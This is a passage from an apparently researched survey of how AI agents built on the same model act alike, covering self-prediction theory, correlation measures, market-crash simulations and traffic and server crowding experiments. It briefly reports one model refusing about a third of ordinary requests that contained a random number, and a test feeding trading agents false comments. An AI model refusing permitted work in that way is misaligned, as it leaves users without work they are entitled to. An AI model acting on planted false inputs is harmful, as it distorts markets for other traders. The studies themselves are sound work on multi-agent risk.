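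This is a case of performative prediction, because the model's predictions affect the data it learns from next. Weis and colleagues proved that a locally stable point exists under smoothness assumptions. They did not prove that training reaches this point or that the agents do well there.

Meulemans and colleagues develop the theory behind this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, starting from a problem with predicting other agents. If agent A predicts agent B, and B's behaviour depends on B's prediction of A, then A must also predict itself. Standard theory leaves out this self-prediction because it gives the agent beliefs about its environment but treats the agent's own policy as separate.

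An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behavior along with everything else. It updates those beliefs on both its observations and its own actions. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions converge to the truth, even while the other agents keep learning.

That condition is hard to meet because the set of possible universes has to include agents as complex as the predictor. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a set using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The result can't be run as a program, but it serves as an ideal for comparison. Predictive Policy Improvement is a rough practical version, and the evidence for it comes from the prisoner's dilemma.

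Self-prediction matters most when agents are similar, for example because they run on the same base model. An embedded agent that observes its own choice also learns something about what a similar agent will choose. In the theory, agents expect this similarity from the start because they consider simpler universes more likely, and a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

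Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

### Whether a choice is evidence about a copy's choice

The disagreement over the twin prisoner's dilemma is between two theories of choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes.

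Suppose two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's choice matches the other's with probability p, whether it cooperates or defects. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. According to evidential reasoning, cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is above 0.75. According to causal reasoning, an agent's choice can't change the probability that the other cooperates, so defecting always earns 1 more. Measuring p can't settle the dispute, because causal reasoning recommends defecting even if p is 1.

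Supporters of the evidential view point out that two identical agents earn 1 each if they reason evidentially and nothing if they reason causally. Meulemans and colleagues also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal reasoning leads an agent to make plans it later abandons. From the causal point of view, the evidential agents did well because they had cooperative partners, and either would have earned 2 by defecting.

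In repeated games, the two views often recommend the same action. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat agent causes it to cooperate in the next round, so causal reasoning is enough to recommend cooperation. LOLA, Advantage Alignment and the longer-game methods all rely on this kind of causal influence. The disagreement matters when similar agents choose at the same moment and can't respond to each other afterwards, like the nine buyers that each place one order.

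It also matters less to a developer, who can change every copy's behaviour at once. Even a developer who reasons causally would then choose a policy that works well when all the copies follow it, which is a reason to settle the question during training instead of leaving it to each copy.

An agent that reasons evidentially needs a good estimate of p for the decision it faces. Copies of one model may have different instructions or have seen different information, and copies that agreed on past decisions may not agree on a new one. If an agent assumes that p is 1 when it is 0.6, it expects to earn 1 by cooperating but earns only 0.2 on average. With the correct p, the same reasoning would have led it to defect and earn 0.8 on average.

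## Measuring how alike agents built on the same model act

How alike agents act affects both how well an agent can predict a copy's choice from its own and how far a thousand trading agents can move a price together.

### Why a large group doesn't average out

Suppose N agents each buy (a positive number) or sell (a negative number). Each action has variance σ² and any two actions have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, or Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average action:

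(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as the group grows, because individual differences cancel out. The term ρσ² doesn't contain N, so adding agents never reduces it. With σ² = 1, the variance of the average is:

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.5005 |

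The correlation ρ among N agents can also be expressed as an effective number of independent agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The average action of a thousand agents varies about as much as the average of two independent agents if their correlation is 0.5, and of ten if it is 0.1.

An evaluator who tests a thousand such agents one at a time will find that each can safely ignore its own effect. But if the correlation between the agents' actions is 0.5, the group's average action still has half the variance of a single agent's action. The earlier formula for the imbalance between purchases and sales is the square root of the formula for this variance, multiplied by the group's trading volume.

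The formula describes how much the average action varies around its mean, so it leaves out any constant bias. If every agent independently buys 80% of the time and otherwise sells, the correlation between them is zero, but a large group will almost always buy far more than it sells. Evaluators should report the average action as well as ρ.

### Three ways to measure likeness

The agreement rate is the chance that two agents give the same answer. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 times to name a city, and it answers Paris 40 times and Tokyo 10 times. The chance that two of these answers match is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9)/(50 × 49), or 67%. For two different models, the evaluator multiplies their shares of each answer and adds the products. The agreement rate doesn't require a known correct answer, but it can't replace the correlation ρ. The agents that independently buy 80% of the time agree 68%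 of the time, although their correlation is zero.

When questions have correct answers, the evaluator can compare the models' mistakes. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared faults, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The evaluator can instead mark each answer right or wrong and correlate the two models' marks, or take the questions both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same answer.

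A trading decision has no single correct answer, but part of it is a justified response to the facts. The evaluator removes that part by fitting each agent's actions to the information that justifies them, then correlates the residuals, which are what remains. Suppose two traders each buy 5 units when a share is underpriced by 10 and sell 5 when it is overpriced by 10. Upbeat news leads one of them to buy 2 more and the other to buy 2 fewer, and gloomy news does the reverse. If all four combinations of price and news are equally likely, the correlation between their orders is 0.72, but the correlation between their residuals is −1 because their reactions to the news are exactly opposite. The result depends on which information the evaluator counts as a justification.

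### When matching pays and when differing pays

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether agents can adjust how alike they are. They asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In another, participants earned a reward only if their answer matched a randomly chosen partner's, and in the last only if it differed. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' prompts just mentioned a reward. Each model answered each question 50 times in each condition, which produced 28,800 answers. The average agreement rates were:

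| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at choosing the same answer and much worse at choosing different ones. Their answers did change with the incentive. For example, the models chose the number 1 about 6% of the time when any number would do, but 79% of the time when matching was rewarded. A model's probability of matching its copy therefore depends on the decision, and an estimate from one kind of decision can be badly wrong for another.

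When copies were supposed to give different answers, the models mostly interpreted the task correctly, and their written reasoning usually discussed choosing something obscure. But copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can find the same one. Most models could easily list many valid answers. When the researchers told them to write such a list and then pick from it at random, copies agreed 12% of the time. When only one of the two copies used a list, they agreed 4% of the time, so giving copies different procedures helped more than asking both to be random.

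Ballestero and colleagues also tried several simpler changes:

- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. In the ten models they could test, the lowest setting significantly raised agreement in all three conditions. The highest setting lowered it, but not significantly. People remained better at differing at either extreme.
- **Mixing models.** Pairing different models cut agreement from 27% to 9% when differing paid. It also made matching harder.
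- **Saying that the partner is a copy.** On average, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching paid and fell by 2 when differing paid, and neither change was significant. Models without step-by-step reasoning did become significantly better at differing.
- **Personas.** Giving each copy the age, occupation and other details of one of the human participants brought the results closer to those of people, but the models still differed less successfully.

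When two copies of a model were rewarded for differing, the results varied widely by model. Copies of Gemma3-27B still agreed 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time. Reasoning models did better on average. The main data are from November 2025, so current models may differ more successfully.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because it sets many different people against many answers from one model. A person asked twice might also give the same answer twice. The last column of the table gives a closer comparison, in which the gap is smaller but still clear. Unlike the plain prompt, the prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, so some of the change from the plain condition may come from extra reasoning.

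### Mistakes that models share

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

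In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how shared errors affect a group's accuracy. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies picked the correct answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70%.

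Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. In separate tests, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

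Part of the similarity comes from preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so undoing the training to make its errors more varied would also make them more frequent.

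These correlations partly depend on which questions are asked. If some questions are hard for everyone, agents will fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common, and TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because they mislead people. An evaluator should measure the correlation on the kind of decision the agents will make.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. That 20% may include unsuitable applicants whom even perfect judges would have rejected everywhere, so it doesn't measure error alone.

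### Traders that respond to the same information

Ross and colleagues measured how alike seven models trade after removing the response justified by the gap between price and value. Each model chose trades in 64 scenarios, which varied that gap, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers per scenario, subtracted its usual response to the gap, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models.

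The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by a knowledge test or by users' ratings. Capability scores and whether the two models shared a provider together explained about half of the variation in correlation between pairs, but sharing a provider had no significant effect. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and averaging would reduce this only to 0.010, however many models were averaged. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so the average of a large mixed group would vary about as much as the average of two independent models.

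The 21 pairs aren't independent because they come from only seven models. One unusual model affects six pairs, so an ordinary significance test overstates the evidence. The finding on capability is still credible because Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among hundreds of models. The finding on providers is much weaker because the models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only about three pairs shared a provider. In Kim and colleagues' largest dataset, of about 60,000 pairs, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points.

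The figure of 0.48 may also be too high for individual trades. Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness within each model that would make real trades less alike. The researchers subtracted only the response to the price gap, so if two models both reacted sensibly to a trend or an analyst's view, their shared reaction counted as unexplained similarity.

Acting alike can help a market when the shared information is right. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in an asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. They varied the proportions of language-model traders and traders who bought and sold at random. The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's value. With only language-model traders, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, and it was smallest for the model that placed the largest orders for a given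 gap between price and value.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. When the comments were mixed, the language-model traders still improved prices. The researchers ran only three simulations per setting.

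The test with false commentary shows that shared input can be dangerous, but not how much of the damage came from the agents sharing a model. Any trader that believed the comments would have sold, whatever model it ran on. Ross and colleagues distinguish between similarity that comes from the model and similarity that comes from the agents' circumstances, and mixing models reduces only the first. In their market without the false comments, the main shared circumstance was that all agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their trading limits at about the same time.

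In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song tested agents that look up documents before trading. The agents all saw the same cryptocurrency prices and couldn't communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. For a large group, that reduces the effective number of independent agents from about 25 to 2.4. The agents' average profit did not consistently improve. An evaluator could therefore overestimate how alike copies of a model will act in use by giving them all an identical prompt, or underestimate it by giving each copy different documents.

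### Why less herding doesn't mean less similarity

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a study by US Federal Reserve staff, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment on herding that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades, the current price and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding means making the same trade as most earlier traders, regardless of one's own signal.

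Agents running on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment. The professionals did so in 46% to 51%. The agents traded without regard to their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the agents did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

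This is good evidence that these models imitate less than people do. But an agent can act exactly like its copies without imitating them. Suppose the asset is worth 100 and nine agents each follow a separate signal. A majority of them will sell in about 10% of cases. If all nine receive the same signal, they will all sell in 30% of cases. No agent copies another in either case. Hansen and Lee drew the signals separately, so an agent that always obeyed its signal would pass their test perfectly. It would also act exactly like its copies if they all received the same signal. Hansen and Lee say that reliance on similar models is a separate concern that they did not study.

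One variation of the experiment suggests that the models share a fault. The original signals were white and blue. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual association, the models made very few rational decisions. If copies of a model all misinterpret a misleading label in the same way, their errors won't cancel out.

Imitation can also be sensible, because earlier trades contain information. In one version of the experiment, following the crowd was sometimes the most profitable choice, but the agents often failed to do so. They followed the crowd more often when the prompt explained when it would be profitable, but still did so too rarely.

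### From similar decisions to a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated what happens when similar agents trade in a falling market. They first showed GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation, the model held 300 shares, and half the situations included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company. With the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100%, nearly always the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

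The researchers then simulated a market of agents that acted with these measured probabilities. Each agent made its own random draw, so the agents acted alike only because they faced similar prices and news. In a calm market, an agent's order to sell 300 shares would lower a $100 price by about 12 cents, so the agent has little reason to hold back. But with DeepSeek's probabilities, the false headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and every run with 300.

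Some agents also made an existing crash worse without a false headline. The researchers had another trader sell enough shares to push the price down by 9.2%. Agents that followed DeepSeek's probabilities deepened the fall to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. With 800 Gemini agents, the fall was 11.6%. Luna agents made no difference because they all did nothing, which makes them at least as alike as the DeepSeek agents in this situation. The danger therefore depends on what the agents do as well as on how alike they are.

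The numbers of agents apply only to a thinly traded share. They also depend on how the simulator treats speed. A seller who spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, while in one run 400 agents with the same number of shares sold within about four minutes and pushed the price down to about $91. The square-root law does not depend on time in this way. In the simulation, combining an automatic trading halt with hard limits on losses removed the agents' effect on the crash.

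Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reached a different conclusion about the role of shared models. Kohli simulated AI advisers that manage many clients' savings across 20 shares. The effective number of independent advisers, for a very large number of clients, is

1/[(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here h is the part of an adviser's view that is specific to the client, and c is the part of the remainder that all models share. H measures how concentrated clients are on a few providers, and ranges from near 0 to 1, where 1 means a single provider. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and an H of 0.66 based on worldwide chatbot use, the result is 2.0. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5.

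Even so, greater concentration on one provider did not deepen market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation. The models' views mostly moved money between shares, which crowded individual shares but didn't lower the whole market. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut every client's holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a threshold. Using more providers changed the worst losses by 0.2%, while varying the rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and limiting total selling cut them by 63%.

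The two simulations produce different results partly because they use different mechanisms to decide whether agents sell in a crash. Wang and Saxena leave the decision to the language model, so the model's tendencies strongly affect the outcome. Kohli uses a fixed rule that stays the same whichever model is used. An evaluator should therefore identify what makes the agents sell and measure how correlated it is across agents. Correlation measured on ordinary trading days may be a poor guide to what happens in a crash.

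### Groups whose members influence one another

The variance formula uses one value of ρ for groups of every size, which may be wrong if agents adapt to each other. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which every agent ran on the same model. Two agents at a time chose between two words, gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. For large groups, the researchers used choice probabilities they had extracted from the models in advance.

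The groups usually settled on one word, but it wasn't always the one that individual agents preferred. Interaction strengthened some preferences, created others where the agents had started neutral, and reversed a few. Single agents had almost the same preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

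Group size also affected which word the agents settled on. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, early chance events often determined the outcome. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

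These agents earned points for matching, so the results may not carry over to traders or drivers, who often do better by acting differently from each other. But the results show that a developer can't always predict how a group will behave from testing single agents, or how a large group will behave from testing a small one. Where agents can see each other's choices, the safest test is to run the group at several sizes, up to the planned size.

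### Evidence from real markets

There is still little evidence from outside simulations. Most of it comes from outages, when a popular model suddenly becomes unavailable. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 full outages of ChatGPT during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days.

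During ChatGPT outages, trading volume among individual investors fell by 5.6%, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to trade. Share prices also moved together less. The largest common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17.0% at other times, and the part of volatility that came from the whole market fell by 27.5%. These results are consistent with ChatGPT normally leading investors to similar views.

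The link to ChatGPT is indirect, because the study has no data on what investors asked or which accounts used the answers. It infers disagreement between investors from unusual trading volume, which can have other causes. The 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large compared with the 5.6% fall in individual investors' trading. With only 21 outages, chance differences between days could account for some of the drop in volatility.

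Ballestero and colleagues cite a January 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, *When AI Fails*, as field evidence that access to generative AI makes behaviour in cryptocurrency markets more alike. *AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 outages at AI providers with trading records from two blockchains, Ethereum and Base. The outages delayed new trading code, but bots already in use kept trading as before. If a model has led many developers to write similar bots, those bots will continue to act alike while the model is offline, so comparing trading during outages with trading at other times won't detect this similarity.

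## Keeping similar agents from crowding a shared resource

When agents compete for a road, a server or a charging point, each does best by choosing what the others avoid. This is hard for copies of one model, because reasoning that leads one copy to the quieter option tends to lead the others there too. To use the whole resource, the agents have to make different choices, either by chance or because someone arranges it.

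### One warning to fifty drivers

In their two-road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues found that a single sentence in a traffic message could decide whether agents spread out. A road used by n of the N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so with an even split everyone takes 60 minutes. If a share p of the drivers uses one road, the average trip takes

60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes

The main runs lasted 60 days and used 50 agents on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Each agent saw its own roads and travel times for the previous five days, along with the day's broadcast, if there was one. The researchers ran each of four versions ten times:

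| Daily broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 66% | 71 |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 71% | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 4% | 7% | 95 |

Without a broadcast, almost every agent left whichever road had just been slow, so the traffic jam changed roads every day. The tip split the agents fairly evenly. With the warning, nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road. The warning added between 27 and 32 minutes to the average trip in every pair of runs, and the jam persisted in runs extended to 100 days.

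With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. If only one agent had switched roads, its trip would have taken 26 minutes. A single agent's effect on travel times was too small to matter, so the agents' mistake was misjudging what the other drivers would do.

Each agent apparently stayed where it was because it expected the others to follow the tip and fill the recommended road. It didn't allow for the others reading the same warning and drawing the same conclusion. Thinking one step further would not have helped if everyone had done it, because an agent that expects all the others to stay should switch, and then all 50 switch. Agents that reason identically from the same information end up on the same road, however many steps they take. They can still all follow one rule successfully if each tosses a coin to choose its road. Both roads then take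 equally long on average, so no agent gains by doing anything else, and the average trip takes 60.8 minutes.

The agents' explanations mostly mentioned other drivers, which fits this account, but a model's stated reasons don't establish how it reached its choice. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. In similar runs with 20 agents, only 3% switched roads after a slow trip, while those that had a fast trip on the empty road always went back to the crowded one the next day. Every prompt also asked agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

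Small changes to the message had large effects. With the original warning, the average trip took 95 minutes. One rewording lowered the average to 83, but a more forceful warning, which said that blindly following the advice could backfire, put practically every agent on one road and raised it to 99.8. Adding the previous day's travel times to the original warning cut the average to 86, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80 because too many agents then took the emptier road.

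A better message also took time to work. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents chose the empty road at once and jammed it. From day 36 to day 50, trips averaged between 67 and 74 minutes.

### Other models and more reasoning

The researchers repeated the tip and the warning with other models and settings, five times each. The average trips, in minutes, were:

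| Model | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the harm from the warning in GPT-5.4 mini, but it made things worse in GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. With reasoning, Luna agents jammed one road even when they received only the tip. About 88% of Luna's explanations for ignoring the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the model seems to have supplied the warning itself. Developers can't assume that a newer model or more reasoning will fix the problem.

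### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. Their trips averaged 62 minutes both with travel times and with the tip plus warning, which is as good as a group of that size would do by tossing coins. GPT agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip plus warning.

People did well because they differed from one another. Some usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept the same habit throughout the session, so the two groups roughly balanced. Among the GPT agents that received the warning, 98 out of 100 followed the tip on fewer than 10% of days. The comparison isn't exact, because the people earned a bonus for short trips and their instructions didn't ask them to anticipate other drivers. But the result agrees with older experiments in which people decided whether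 to enter a market with limited room. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), total entry in those experiments settled near capacity, although individual choices remained hard to predict.

The researchers then mixed people and GPT agents in 24 groups of 20, all of which received the tip and the warning:

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
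| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people increasingly took it. In groups with 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. They did this without knowing how many agents there were. On average, they guessed that 63% to 69% of the players were AI, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

When 15 agents all take one road, five people can minimize the group's average travel time by taking the other, which brings the average to 70 minutes. The people came close to that, but they got almost all of the benefit. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. If these agents had been driving for clients, the people who delegated the choice would have had longer trips, on average, than those who chose for themselves. Evaluators should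 therefore report the average travel time for each type of participant as well as for the whole group. The exact effect of adding agents is less certain, because the researchers filled the groups that needed the most people first, so group make-up was linked to when people arrived.

### The El Farol bar

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur described a bar called El Farol that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language models play this game in groups of three or four. An agent won a round if it went and the bar was within capacity, or if it stayed home and the bar was overcrowded.

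The bar had room for two of the four agents. It was overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds for the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8% for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to go, the rate would have been 31.25%.

The coin toss is a demanding standard because agents were prompted to win as often as possible, not to prevent overcrowding. An agent that stays home wins only if all three others go, which gives agents an incentive to go. If each agent goes with a probability of about 0.65, none can win more often by changing its own probability, and the bar is overcrowded 57% of the time. The smaller models did about as well as selfish players choosing independently in this way, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

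The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that capability makes crowding worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and the method of adding randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. In groups of three larger models with room for one, personality alone changed the overcrowding rate from 25% when all the agents were cautious to 89% when all were optimistic.

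The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. The bar is overcrowded when at least three of the four agents are there, so if this happens in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent is in an overcrowded bar in at least 54% of rounds. But when Mori and Johnson sorted agents by behaviour, they placed 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model runs in a category whose members were in an overcrowded bar in only 21% of rounds on average.

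### Nine jobs and two servers

Agents can also crowd a resource when the information they share is correct and useful. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then came back with room for six, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. If a server received too many jobs, it processed a random selection of them, and the other agents had to try again.

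To study the last decision by itself, the researchers scripted the earlier rounds so that nine agents still had unfinished jobs. They then showed all nine a record of a job that A had just completed. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs finished is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents choose A, six jobs finish and B goes unused. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight finish, which is the maximum. But the agents had identical prompts and couldn't communicate, so each chose A with the same probability. The average number of finished jobs is highest, at 7.40, when that probability is about 0.74. Even then, the group finishes eight jobs only about 54% of the time, because too few or too many agents often choose B.

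Crowding onto A was against the agents' own interest. If eight others choose A, an agent that joins them has a six in nine chance of finishing its job, while B would certainly process it. Selfish agents that knew the capacities and predicted each other correctly would choose A with probability 0.81 and finish 7.29 jobs on average. That is only about a tenth of a job fewer than if they all used the best common probability, whereas crowding onto A finishes 1.40 fewer.

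The researchers tested five models in 24 groups each. They also tried adding a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in another, each received a different one. The average number of jobs finished was:

| Model | No record of A's success | Record | Record and the same number | Record and different numbers |
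|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | not tested | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Once they saw the record, four of the models sent almost every job to A. Gemini made the opposite mistake and sent about two-thirds of its jobs to the smaller server. Withholding the record didn't solve the problem, since Sol finished barely two jobs without it. Telling agents how many others were competing wasn't enough either. When the researchers told Luna and Haiku that nine agents remained, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's average choice across two versions of the status report didn't change.

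Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini a great deal. The researchers isolated the reason by using the same set of prompts in the same-number and different-number versions of the test and changing only which agents were grouped together. Sol agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number, and 158 times when it didn't. But none of the 24 groups that shared a number finished all eight jobs, while nine of the groups with different numbers did. For Gemini, the figures were one and 13. An evaluator who tested these agents one at a time would have found almost no difference between the two versions.

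Shared information can also make agents move together when nothing is broken. In a test with both servers working throughout, 16 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the last round. All 16 chose server A, the ten that A turned away all moved to B, and the eight that B turned away all moved back to A. Without these totals, agents that failed at A mostly tried it again, and the jobs finished sooner.

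Whether crowding wastes anything depends on how much capacity and time remain. Suppose n jobs are left, A and B can process a and b jobs per round, and there are h rounds to go. If every agent chooses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

This is 8 − 6 = 2 with nine jobs and one round, and zero with six jobs or with a second round. Haiku's results matched the formula in every setting tested. Good news was harmful when A came back with room for only three jobs. In that case, showing Luna agents the record raised the share choosing A from 36% to 91% and cut the jobs finished from 4.71 to 3.75.

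### How supposedly random choices line up

Many prompts already contain something that could make agents behave differently, such as a ticket number or a record identifier. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* that these can instead make agents behave more alike.

Agents in groups of four each chose whether to take part in an activity. Their shared goal was to get the fraction taking part, f, close to one third, and the error was (f − ⅓)². If each agent took part independently with probability one third, the average error would be 0.056. The prompt included a 32-character hexadecimal identifier.

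GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually treated the identifier as a very large number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, as an identifier starting with 2 does and one starting with c doesn't. When each agent had its own random identifier, errors were low, at about 0.04 to 0.05. When the four agents saw the same identifier, all four made the same choice in 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. The errors rose to 0.21 and 0.19, worse than the 0.11 that would result if nobody ever took part. Each agent still took part at about the right rate, so a check of individual rates would have missed the problem.

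Giving the agents different identifiers was not always enough. Many databases issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation. At current dates, these identifiers all fall in the lowest 1% of the range, so more than 90% of Sol and Gemini agents in groups with such identifiers took part.

The researchers then told agents to take part with probability one third, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Giving each agent its own random number between 0 and 1 worked. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when the number was below one third.

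### Ways of spreading demand

Software can easily generate a fresh random number for each agent and each decision, but developers have to test whether the model uses it. In the two-server experiment, the number didn't affect Haiku's choices and barely affected Luna's. Opus's result got worse because it refused to answer 72 of the 216 requests that contained a random number.

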